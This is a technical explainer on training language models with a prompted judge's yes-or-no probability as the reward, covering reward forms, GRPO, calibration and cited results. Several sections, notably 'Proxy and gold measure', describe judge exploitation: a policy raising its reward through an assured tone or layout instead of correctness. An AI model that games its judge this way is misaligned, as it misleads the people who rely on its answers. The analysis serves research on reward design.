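# Using a prompted judge's yes-or-no probability as a training reward

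## What a yes-or-no judge reward is

A yes-or-no judge reward is a score used to train one language model, the policy, based on the output of another, the judge. The judge is an ordinary language model that follows a written prompt called the judge instruction. A developer gives it a question and the policy's proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" as the score. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a model using scores for its own attempts, then makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The judge's weights normally stay fixed while the policy changes.

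*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) discusses a school math problem that makes a good test case. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of her working time that went on editing. The proposed solution adds up the hours correctly (4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5), but then divides 90 minutes, instead of 1.5 hours, by 7.5 and gets 12%. The correct answer is 20%.

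Now give a judge the problem and the solution, followed by "Is the final answer correct? Answer Yes or No." A language model computes a number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities for the next token: each token gets *e* raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Yes" has a logit of 21.0 and "No" has 19.6. The gap is 1.4, so "Yes" is *e*^1.4, or about four times, as probable as "No". Rescaling the two so that they sum to one gives

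$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})}} \approx 0.80$$

where *z* stands for a logit. The rescaling throws away whatever probability the judge gave to other tokens, such as a lower-case "yes". *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a study of decision models for AI agents on long tasks, computes the score of its one-token judge with this formula. A developer can also reward the logarithm of the probability or the logit gap itself, and the choice changes what training does.

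So a wrong answer would earn 0.80 out of 1. That figure is plausible, because Zhang and colleagues also trained a conventional verifier, which outputs a correctness score directly, and it gave the same solution 0.84. Another of their verifiers, which wrote out a check of each step before answering Yes or No, gave it 0.25.

The judge in this example was reference-free, meaning it had no correct solution to look at and had to find the slip unaided. A reference-based judge has the correct answer in its prompt and only needs to compare, but somebody must already have that answer. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) tested both kinds on pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, from the small model to be trained, and counted how often the judge scored the right one higher. On AIME, a hard high-school competition,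 the open model Qwen3-8B did so for 91.0% of pairs when scored by its yes-probability with no reference, and for 97.4% when it saw the answer and graded from 1 to 10. On 200 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, it did slightly better without the reference (88.0%) than with it (86.5%). However, the two setups also differed in scoring format. A ten-point scale produces ties, which this test counts as failures, so the GSM8K result probably understates how much a reference helps.

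### Why people train on it

In mathematics, the obvious alternative to a judge is a program that compares the final answer with a stored one. Most tasks have no such program. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give medical consultation and creative writing as examples in *Grad2Reward*. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* that human feedback does not scale and that automatic checkers tend to cover one narrow domain each.

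Even in mathematics, checkers miss many right answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 750 answers to 250 problems, chosen because their answers are hard to verify mechanically. The strictest checker accepted only 10.1% of the right answers and the best accepted 68.4%, and both accepted almost no wrong ones. A reward model (a network trained to score answers), at its most lenient threshold, accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. The same trade-off between missing right answers and accepting wrong ones applies to a prompted judge. Accepting wrong answers is the more worrying error in training, because it rewards the policy for being wrong.

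A second reason to use the yes-probability is that it reflects how confident the judge is. A verdict reward gives 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", so answers with yes-probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 get the same reward. Shen and colleagues argue that the graded number preserves information about the quality of the reasoning that a hard 0 or 1 loses. This helps only to the extent that higher numbers go with better answers, which a developer has to check for each judge and task.

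Shen and colleagues need only one forward pass through the judge for each reward, because the judge reads the solution once and produces one token. Reading still takes compute, as solutions to AIME problems run to around 10,000 tokens, but a model reads text in parallel and writes it one token at a time, so a judge that writes a long critique first is much slower. However, a judge that must answer at once can't work through the problem, and in *Generative Verifiers* the version that reasoned first caught subtle errors that the immediate version missed.

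### Where the idea came from

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had models answer questions, then showed each model its own answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They called the probability of the first option P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated, meaning it did not match how often the answers were right. Including twenty examples improved it considerably. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with P(True) above one half were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. They also found that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible, which is a problem when a model is used to judge itself.

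Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used such probabilities in training, but indirectly. They gave a feedback model two replies to the same prompt and a written principle for choosing the less harmful one. Its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" became labels for training a separate preference model, which supplied the reward. Graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1, which Bai and colleagues attributed to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its reasoning already settled on an answer, so the probabilities were nearly 0 or 1. Restricting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

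*Generative Verifiers* (2024) supplied the form that later work uses. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" to rank candidate solutions and keep the best. The version that reasons first and averages over 32 attempts raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The one-token version did about as well as a conventional verifier, or slightly better. Unlike a judge reward as defined above, the verifier was fine-tuned for the job and only chose among finished answers. It beat a larger prompted model in these experiments, though that was a 2024 model and the gap may not hold for current ones. Zhang and colleagues left its use in reinforcement learning to future work.

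Rentschler and Roberts trained a four-billion-parameter policy this way without a specially trained verifier. The reward was the judge's probability of "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?", and the judge was not shown the true answers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from roughly 30% to above 90%, close to that of a run that used the true answers. Experiments in this area typically use school mathematics and small policies, as this one did, so the result may not carry over to large models or to essays.

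### One step of training

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the judge scores each one. The trainer then computes an advantage for every answer, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

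Here *r* is the reward and *G* is the number of answers. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. The training objective limits these changes by capping how much any one update gains from changing a token's probability and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the policy. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while Rentschler and Roberts sampled six.

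Four answers with yes-probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With a verdict reward, all four would get 1, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if each answer has probability *p* of getting a 1, all the rewards in a group agree with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight. Among the other groups, an even split between 1s and 0s gives the largest update.

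Yes-probabilities almost never tie, so nearly every group produces an update, even when all eight answers in the group are wrong. A perfect checker would give those eight answers the same reward, which would leave the policy unchanged. The graded reward instead ranks them by the judge's yes-probability and trains the policy toward the highest-scoring one. That answer may be the closest to correct, or it may only have the tidiest layout.

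Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Four answers at 0.990, 0.989, 0.988 and 0.987 get almost exactly the same advantages as the four above, although a difference of 0.001 is probably noise. Without the division, the largest advantage in this group would be 0.0015 instead of 1.34. Some variants do leave it out, but because it gives questions unequal weight depending on how much their rewards vary, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out. Rentschler and Roberts leave it out for this reason.

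### Two meanings of "dense"

Researchers call rewards dense or sparse in two largely unrelated senses. Tao and colleagues call a reward dense when it is a graded score for a whole answer rather than a checker's 0 or 1. Zhang, Lu and colleagues call a reward dense when it goes to each token, so they count any single score for a whole answer as sparse. They divide the reward among the tokens according to how much each contributed to the judge's True-or-False decision. *TOPReward* (2026) describes a robotics version. A model that reads video gives a probability to "True" for the statement that the robot has completed its task, and the logarithm of that probability is the score for each partial stretch of the recording.

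The yes-probability of a finished answer is therefore dense in the first sense and sparse in the second. It distinguishes more finely between answers but doesn't show where the mistake is within one. In Carol's problem, the correct sum of 7.5 hours and the faulty division get the same advantage. From here on, "dense reward" on its own means a graded reward.

### Proxy and gold measure

Trainers use the judge's yes-probability as a proxy for correctness because it is easy to compute. A gold label is a trusted measure of correctness that the policy does not train on, such as a comparison with known answers that the trainer sets aside.

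A judge's acceptance rate can rise even when the policy's accuracy does not. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time. The judge then accepts 55% of all answers. If training raises the policy's accuracy to 70%, the acceptance rate rises to 69%. It also rises to 69% if accuracy stays at 50% but the wrong answers change so that the judge accepts 48% of them, for instance because the policy has adopted a more assured tone or learned to restate its conclusion. This second kind of rise is judge exploitation, and the reward curve looks the same in both cases. GRPO doesn't distinguish between them either, because it reinforces whatever separates high scores from low ones within a group, and a change of tone may well be easier to learn than better arithmetic.

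Optimizing against an imperfect reward was a problem before prompted judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models to imitate it, then optimized policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

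*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stretch where true reward strictly falls as proxy reward rises. A policy can start exploiting a judge well before that. In the example above, accuracy never dropped, so a developer who watched only for a drop would have missed the exploitation. Rentschler and Roberts eventually saw a drop with their yes-or-no reward, when they kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), how soon a policy finds a weakness depends both on how often it already produces the relevant pattern and on how often the judge accepts that pattern.

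## Turning two token probabilities into a reward

A judge's forward pass produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but training requires a single number. A developer has to decide which tokens count as a yes, whether to rescale the probability of yes against that of no, and what function of the result to use as the reward. A mistake in either of the first two decisions adds noise to every reward.

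### Which tokens count as a yes

Most vocabularies contain several tokens that mean yes, each with its own logit: "Yes", "yes" and "YES", with and without a leading space. Suppose a judge gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.30 to "yes", 0.15 to "No" and 0.05 to everything else. Counting only the capitalized forms gives a yes-probability of 0.50/0.65, or 0.77. Counting "yes" as well gives 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. This error matters because the split between spellings can shift from one answer to the next, which gives two equally convincing answers different rewards. A constant error of this size would do little harm, because GRPO only compares answers with each other.

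The safe procedure is to add up the variants first:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_{v \in V_{\text{Yes}}} P(v), \qquad P(\text{No}) = \sum_{v \in V_{\text{No}}} P(v)$$

Here *V* is the set of tokens the developer accepts for each answer. The variants that matter depend on the tokenizer and the last characters of the prompt, so printing the judge's top ten tokens for a few dozen examples helps identify them.

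Another solution is to choose labels with few variants. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains a small model to write answers that a larger model mistakes for its own, and the larger model must reply with a single character, 1 or 0. *TOPReward*, the robotics method, chose its label by comparing token probabilities on successful and failed robot recordings. The probability of "True" at the final step differed more between the two groups than that of any other token, including "Yes". This comparison requires some labelled examples and is worth repeating for each new judge.

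The score also depends on the text around the question. Chat models normally receive their input inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Adding a template to the *TOPReward* prompt weakened the rank correlation between score and elapsed time on successful recordings, where the score should rise as the robot works. The correlation fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. Part of the reason may be that *TOPReward* uses the raw probability of "True", so anything that makes the model less likely to reply with a bare label lowers the score, whatever the video shows.

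### Whether to rescale over the two answers

Write *M* for the total probability on the two permitted answers, P(Yes) + P(No), and *p* for the rescaled yes-probability, P(Yes)/*M*. Then

$$\log P(\text{Yes}) = \log p + \log M$$

A raw log-probability mixes how strongly the judge favours yes over no (*p*) with how likely it is to answer in the requested form at all (*M*). If two answers both have *p* = 0.80, but *M* is 0.95 for one and 0.60 for the other, their raw log-probabilities differ by 0.46. Lowering *p* from 0.80 to 0.505 at a fixed *M* would make the same difference. Rentschler and Roberts use the raw form, while *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* uses a rescaled one.

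Rescaling removes log *M* from the reward, but it also hides the cases where *M* is small and *p* is a ratio of two leftovers. This does happen. In a side experiment, *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* showed the judge two answers and asked for the index, 0 or 1, of the one it was more likely to have written. The two labels held at least 90% of the probability in only 49.6% of calls on commonsense questions and 60.1% on GSM8K. The label the judge actually produced matched the more probable of the two in about 87% of calls. I would therefore be wrong to treat rescaling as a free fix; 

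In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) set the reward to P(Yes) if the judge's decision is yes and 1 − P(No) if it is no. The two formulas give the same reward when *M* is 1. Otherwise, the second formula gives a higher reward because it includes the leftover probability. With P(Yes) = 0.30 and P(No) = 0.50, the answer gets a reward of 0.30 if the judge accepts it and 0.50 if the judge rejects it. The rescaled value is 0.375 in both cases.

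### Four forms of the reward

Most of the remaining choice is about shape. Let *g* be the logit gap, which equals log P(Yes) − log P(No). Each common reward is a function of it:

| Reward | Formula | Gain in reward per unit of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1/(1 + *e*^−*g*) | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| log *p* | −log(1 + *e*^−*g*) | 1 − *p* |
| Logit gap | *g* | 1 |
| Verdict | 1 if *g* > 0, otherwise 0 | 0, apart from a jump at *g* = 0 |

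As the last column shows, the reward *p* is nearly flat when the judge is confident of either yes or no, so it mainly distinguishes answers the judge is undecided about. Log *p* is nearly flat only when the judge is confident of yes, and the logit gap is never flat.

Suppose the policy writes four answers with yes-probabilities of 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999. Standardizing each form within the group, as GRPO does, gives these advantages:

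| Reward | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | −1.70 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| log *p* | −1.71 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Logit gap | −1.32 | −0.47 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Verdict | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Here *p* and log *p* have almost the same effect: both push the policy away from the doubtful answer and hardly distinguish the top two. The logit gap also pushes the policy away from the answer at 0.90, and pushes it three times as hard toward 0.999 as toward 0.99, because the odds of a yes rise roughly tenfold at each step, from 1 to 9 to 99 to 999. This is useful if the last decimal places of the judge's probability track quality, but if they track tone or layout, the logit gap keeps rewarding changes to tone or layout in answers the judge already accepts. The verdict reward is the same for every answer above one half.

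On a hard question the yes-probabilities might be 0.001, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50 instead:

| Reward | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | −0.74 | −0.70 | −0.26 | 1.70 |
| log *p* | −1.40 | −0.42 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Logit gap | −1.35 | −0.45 | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| Verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now log *p* behaves like the logit gap. It spreads out the bottom three answers more than *p* does, and it gives the answer at 0.10 a higher reward than the one at 0.01 because its probability of a yes is ten times as high. The verdict reward is zero for every answer, since none has a probability above one half.

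The two forms also optimize different averages. Training on *p* raises the average yes-probability, which is the share of answers the judge would accept if it sampled its reply. Training on log *p* penalizes rejections more heavily. Before any standardizing, one answer at 0.001 lowers the total reward about as much as ten at 0.50. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* justifies using log *p* on the grounds that its average can never exceed the log of the average *p*, so raising the average of log *p* also raises a lower bound on the log of the average *p*.

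Log *p* does need a limit, because it falls without bound as *p* approaches zero. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* clips *p* to between one in a million and one minus that, so the lowest possible reward is −13.8. A single answer at that limit can still hide the differences among the others in its group. If the 0.50 in the first example drops to one in a million, the log *p* advantages become −1.73, 0.57, 0.58 and 0.58, almost the same as with the verdict reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves the general result that, as one reward in a group falls without limit, its own advantage levels off and all the others converge on a single value, which erases the ranking among them.

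### Several questions and several judges

A developer may want answers that are correct and also short, or may not trust a single judge. RLME, the method of Rentschler and Roberts, combines any number of questions and judges in one weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{j,k} v_j\, w_k \log p_{jk}(x, y)$$

*x* is the problem, *y* is the policy's answer, and *p* with subscripts *j* and *k* is the raw probability that judge *j* gives to the desired reply to question *k*, which need not be "Yes". The developer fixes the question weights *w* and the judge weights *v* in advance. Rentschler and Roberts used the formula to train for accuracy and brevity together, and also to average four judges.

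Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a low score on one question is hard to offset with high scores on others. With two equally weighted questions, an answer that scores 0.60 on both has a total of −1.02, and one that scores 0.99 and 0.30 has −1.21. The balanced answer has the higher sum of logs, although the lopsided one has the higher average probability (0.645 against 0.60). Summing logs therefore works well when an answer must meet every requirement. It works less well for a panel of judges, because a very low score from one eccentric judge can outweigh the others' approval.

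Each score's effect on the ranking also depends on how much it varies within a group, not just on its weight. If the correctness scores in a group are nearly equal and the brevity scores vary widely, brevity determines the ranking even with a small weight.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Standardized advantages stay the same if every reward in the group is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same constant, so the base of the logarithm doesn't matter, and neither does rescaling the logit gap with fitted constants. But standardizing also discards the overall size of the gaps between the answers' scores, as the earlier example of four scores near 0.99 showed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) states formally that dividing by the spread keeps the sign of every advantage and weights each group by the inverse of its spread.

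*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which an AI agent fails every attempt in a group and the attempts differ only in a tiny supplementary score. A yes-or-no judge creates the same situation whenever it gives four wrong answers almost equal scores.

In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, at most 1.1% of groups had four equal rewards when the reward was log *p*, compared with between 74% and 93% when it came from a correctness checker. Such ties become more common as a policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) reports that with rewards of 0 or 1, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as a seven-billion-parameter model trained, and that accuracy levelled off at the same time.

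How much of the extra signal is real? *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* offers a rare measurement, from 951 groups in which all four of the policy's Python programs failed their tests. In 259 of these groups, some programs passed a larger share of the individual checks than others. The program that passed more had the higher reward in 61.8% of pairs, with a 95% interval of 57.8% to 66.0%. That is better than chance, but it points the wrong way almost four times in ten. In the remaining 692 groups the checks showed no difference between the programs, and the reward nearly always ranked them anyway. (The judge in this experiment was estimating authorship, so a judge of correctness might do better.)

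Leaving out the division, as Rentschler and Roberts do, keeps small differences small, but it also makes the scale of the reward matter. In both examples above, the standard deviation of *p* is 0.20, but the standard deviation of log *p* is 0.29 in the first group and 2.35 in the second. Without division, log *p* therefore gives about eight times as much weight to the question on which the judge gives lower probabilities. Researchers disagree about whether to divide. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* cites a defence of division on reasoning benchmarks, but argues that the defence fails when a tiny added score supplies most of the variation in a group.

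### Comparisons in training

The most direct comparison of the four forms is a pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much stronger model. Each run lasted 374 updates with groups of four answers, on either GSM8K or KodCode, a set of Python programming tasks. The untrained policy scored 60.7% and 45.8% on the respective validation questions. The gains, in percentage points, were:

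| Reward | GSM8K | KodCode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| log *p* | 21.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Logit gap | 15.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| *p* | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Verdict | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Log *p* came first on both tasks, but each row comes from a single random seed, and the standard errors of the mean gains are 1.8 to 2.0 points. Log *p*'s 6.0-point lead over the verdict reward is probably real for these runs, but the order of the middle two could easily be chance. Results might change more between repeated runs than the standard errors suggest, since the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 4 points in the main experiments.

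Log *p* can also be expected to do well in this setting because it separates low-probability answers that *p* leaves close together. The judge had to say whether it had written each answer itself, and it initially gave the policy's answers an average probability of only about 0.32 on GSM8K and 0.35 on KodCode. With a judge of correctness that accepts most answers, *p* and log *p* would be much more alike.

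Su and colleagues compared verdicts with graded probabilities on a larger scale, training a seven-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions. One set was school mathematics and the other covered college-level exams in many subjects. Unlike the judges in most of this literature, theirs had a reference answer and saw only the last step of the solution. With a prompted 72-billion-parameter judge, the accuracies were:

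| Training algorithm | Mathematics, verdict | Mathematics, graded | Multi-subject, verdict | Multi-subject, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 62.7% | 62.3% | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| REINFORCE++ | 61.6% | 61.2% | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| RLOO | 61.6% | 62.4% | 28.4% | 30.6% |

All three algorithms reinforce answers that score above a baseline, and differ mainly in how they compute that baseline. In mathematics, the form of the reward made almost no difference. Su and colleagues suggest this is because matching a final answer to a reference is so easy that the judge's probabilities are nearly 0 or 1. On the multi-subject exams, the graded reward gained 2 to 4 points under REINFORCE and RLOO but lost 1.5 under REINFORCE++. A smaller judge, fine-tuned for the task, produced a similar pattern. The same 72-billion-parameter model also graded the final tests, so some of these gains could reflect its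 biases, although its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

Making a reward graded clearly isn't enough to improve results. Su and colleagues tried a graded reward based on word overlap with the reference answer, and training with it under REINFORCE gave 41.7% in mathematics, against 57.2% with a 0-or-1 match. Neither this study nor the pilot compares all four forms using a judge that assesses correctness without a reference answer, which is the case that matters most here. Log *p* with clipping is a reasonable first choice, but there is little evidence for it.

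### When the judge reasons first

A judge that writes out an analysis before answering catches more errors, but it loses most of the gradation in its yes-probability. The relation between the two is

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x, y)\, P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c)$$

where *c* is a possible analysis. Suppose 70% of the analyses that the judge might write would conclude that the answer is right. Averaged over all of them, the probability of a yes is about 0.70. But any single analysis usually states its conclusion, and the final token merely repeats it, so the developer sees something like 0.999 or 0.001. The uncertainty is still there, but it now lies in which analysis the judge happened to write. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that this sharpening can make a judge worse.

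For this reason Bai and colleagues clamped their preference labels to between 40% and 60%. A looser clamp, at 20% and 80%, helped less, and without any clamp the trained policies gave more extreme responses. Clamping may help because a preference model must score two replies 4.6 logits apart to fit a label of 99% exactly, but only 0.4 logits apart to fit a label of 60%.

Clamping does much less for a direct reward under GRPO. It turns a group of 0.001s and 0.999s into 0.4s and 0.6s, but dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages as without the clamp. Clamping does turn near-ties, such as 0.998 and 0.999, into exact ties, so the policy doesn't learn from the difference.

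Sampling several verdicts recovers the gradation. If *m* of *K* independent verdicts are yes, *m*/*K* estimates the average probability with a standard error of at most 1/(2√*K*). With ten verdicts, the error can reach 0.158, which is too large to rank answers of similar quality reliably. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* used ten verdicts per answer from GPT-5 Mini, which returned only text, so a run with 8,000 answers took 80,000 judgments. It set the reward to log((*m* + 1)/(*K* + 2)), where the added constants avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With one run per task, accuracy rose by 7 to 16 points on three tasks but fell from 55.7% to 33.1% on GSM8K, where the policy shifted to a number format that the accuracy checker rejected.

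The ten verdicts must be sampled randomly, because a deterministic judge would give the same answer every time. If the judge reasons before answering, it must also write a new analysis for each verdict, which repeats the step that uses the most compute.

### Scores for steps and unfinished work

The methods so far score a finished answer, but a developer can also question the judge partway through. *TOPReward* does this with robot videos, computing the log-probability of "True" in a separate forward pass for each partial recording. On 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks, the rank correlation between this score and elapsed time was 0.942 with Qwen3-VL-8B. When the same model was asked to write its progress estimate as a number, the correlation was 0.316. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on another collection of robot datasets, the log-probability score did worse than the written estimate (0.430 against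 0.572), perhaps because Gemini's interface requires a chat template.

A score that simply rose with time would also do well on this measure, so mismatched instructions are a better test. Pairing videos with the wrong task lowered the average final score from −1.68 to −5.04. With the same model, a combination of True-or-False and Yes-or-No log-probability gaps distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC (the chance that a random success outscores a random failure) of 0.939.

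*TOPReward* used the change in score between prefixes to give more weight, during imitation training, to the steps in human demonstrations that made progress. The robots did not learn from these rewards by trial and error. Weighted imitation beat plain imitation on all six tasks, with a total score of 40.7 out of 60 against 28.7, including partial credit. With ten trials per task, the differences on individual tasks are uncertain.

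The same approach extends to written solutions, with a label after each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) takes a language model's probabilities for "+" and "−" after each step and rescales them to sum to 1. The score for a first error at step *j* is the log-probability of "−" there plus the log-probabilities of "+" at all earlier steps. In Carol's problem, suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.95 for the recording time, 0.90 for the total of 7.5 hours and 0.30 for the division, which is the faulty step. A first error at the division then scores highest, at −0.51, compared with −1.36 for no error and −2.35 for a first error at the total.

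Gadetsky and colleagues train a separate step scorer on these scores, judging several solutions together, rather than using the scores directly as rewards. The step scorer locates first errors better than the prompted model, with an F1 score (which balances accuracy on faulty and on flawless solutions) of 58.3 against 49.8 on GSM8K problems. When used as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, it led to average accuracy about 4 points higher than a reward based on checking final answers.

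*Grad2Reward* gets finer detail from a single judgment. Here Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's decision with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. This requires access to the judge's weights. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives an estimate of the token's contribution:

$$b_t = \left(\nabla_{e_t} \log P(z \mid x, y, c)\right)^{\top} e_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}\; r(x,y)$$

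In this formula, *z* is the decision, *c* is now the criterion the judge applies, *e* with a subscript is a token's embedding, and *τ* controls how concentrated the shares are. The shares sum to one, so dividing the reward among the tokens doesn't change its total. Each token's advantage then depends on the rewards from that token to the end of the answer.

The estimate is a linear approximation to what would happen if the token's embedding were zero, and it can be poor for a large network. The softmax also makes every share positive, so a token that counted against the answer still gets a little credit. The method divides up a verdict reward, so a rejected answer leaves no reward to divide. If the judge output "False" for Carol's answer, the method would not single out her faulty division. If the judge wrongly output "True", the tokens that led to the error might get the most credit.

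Even so, the results on open-ended questions were good. On HealthBench, where stronger models graded responses to medical conversations against written criteria, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 32.2 to 39.5 with ordinary GRPO and to 44.5 with token-level rewards. An eight-billion-parameter policy reached 47.8 with ordinary GRPO and 51.1 with token-level rewards. On two medical datasets, the token-level version matched ordinary GRPO in a little over half the training steps.

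How credit is assigned seems to matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues also tried using only the size of each gradient, and report that this too beat ordinary GRPO. But the baseline scores in that comparison are the same as the untrained model's. The size-only versions scored 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench, slightly below the GRPO score in the paper's main results.

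## Checking what the judge's probability means

The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that an answer with a yes-probability of 0.80 has an 80% chance of being right. To find out what the number means, a developer needs a sample of answers with gold labels. The developer has to check both whether the probabilities match how often answers are right and whether right answers score higher than wrong ones, because a judge can pass either check and fail the other.

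### Three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the match between scores and frequencies. The developer sorts *N* answers into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B* with subscript *m* is a bin, acc is the share of right answers in it, and conf is its average score. The Brier score is the average squared distance between each score *p* and its label *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

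$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose three judges score the same four answers to one question, two of them right and two wrong. With ten equal-width bins, the measures are:

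| Judge | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.475 | 0.466 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated but useless as a GRPO reward, because it gives every answer an advantage of zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives a similar example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Judge B is badly calibrated, since its scores average 0.975 when only half the answers are right, but it scores every right answer above every wrong one. As in the earlier example of scores near 0.99, GRPO magnifies the small gaps between scores, so the policy moves toward the right answers.

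Judge C is the best of the three, yet its ECE is worse than judge A's, so it is a mistake to choose a judge by ECE alone. The Brier score ranks judge C first, and it is harder to game because its expected value is lowest when each score equals the true chance of being right. But it ranks judge B below judge A, even though B would make a better reward.

ECE also depends on how the probabilities are binned. Yes-probabilities often pile up near 0 and 1, which leaves equal-width bins in the middle almost empty. Bins that each hold the same number of answers avoid this. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses twelve such bins and reports all three measures, which is a sensible default. AUROC needs no bins, but its estimate is imprecise when there are few labels. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80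 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the error is larger if many of the answers are to the same question.

### What a reward needs

For GRPO, ranking within a group matters most. If a wrong answer scores above a right one, the update favours the wrong answer. *GRRM* (2026), which trains reward models for machine translation, gives this as its main reason for working on ranking.

A judge can have a high AUROC over a whole labelled set even if it can't tell right from wrong answers to the same question. For example, an easy question might have nine right answers out of ten, and a hard one only one out of ten. A judge that gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one has an ECE of zero and an overall AUROC of 0.90. But it has only detected which question is harder. It gives all answers to the same question the same score, so the policy learns nothing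 from it.

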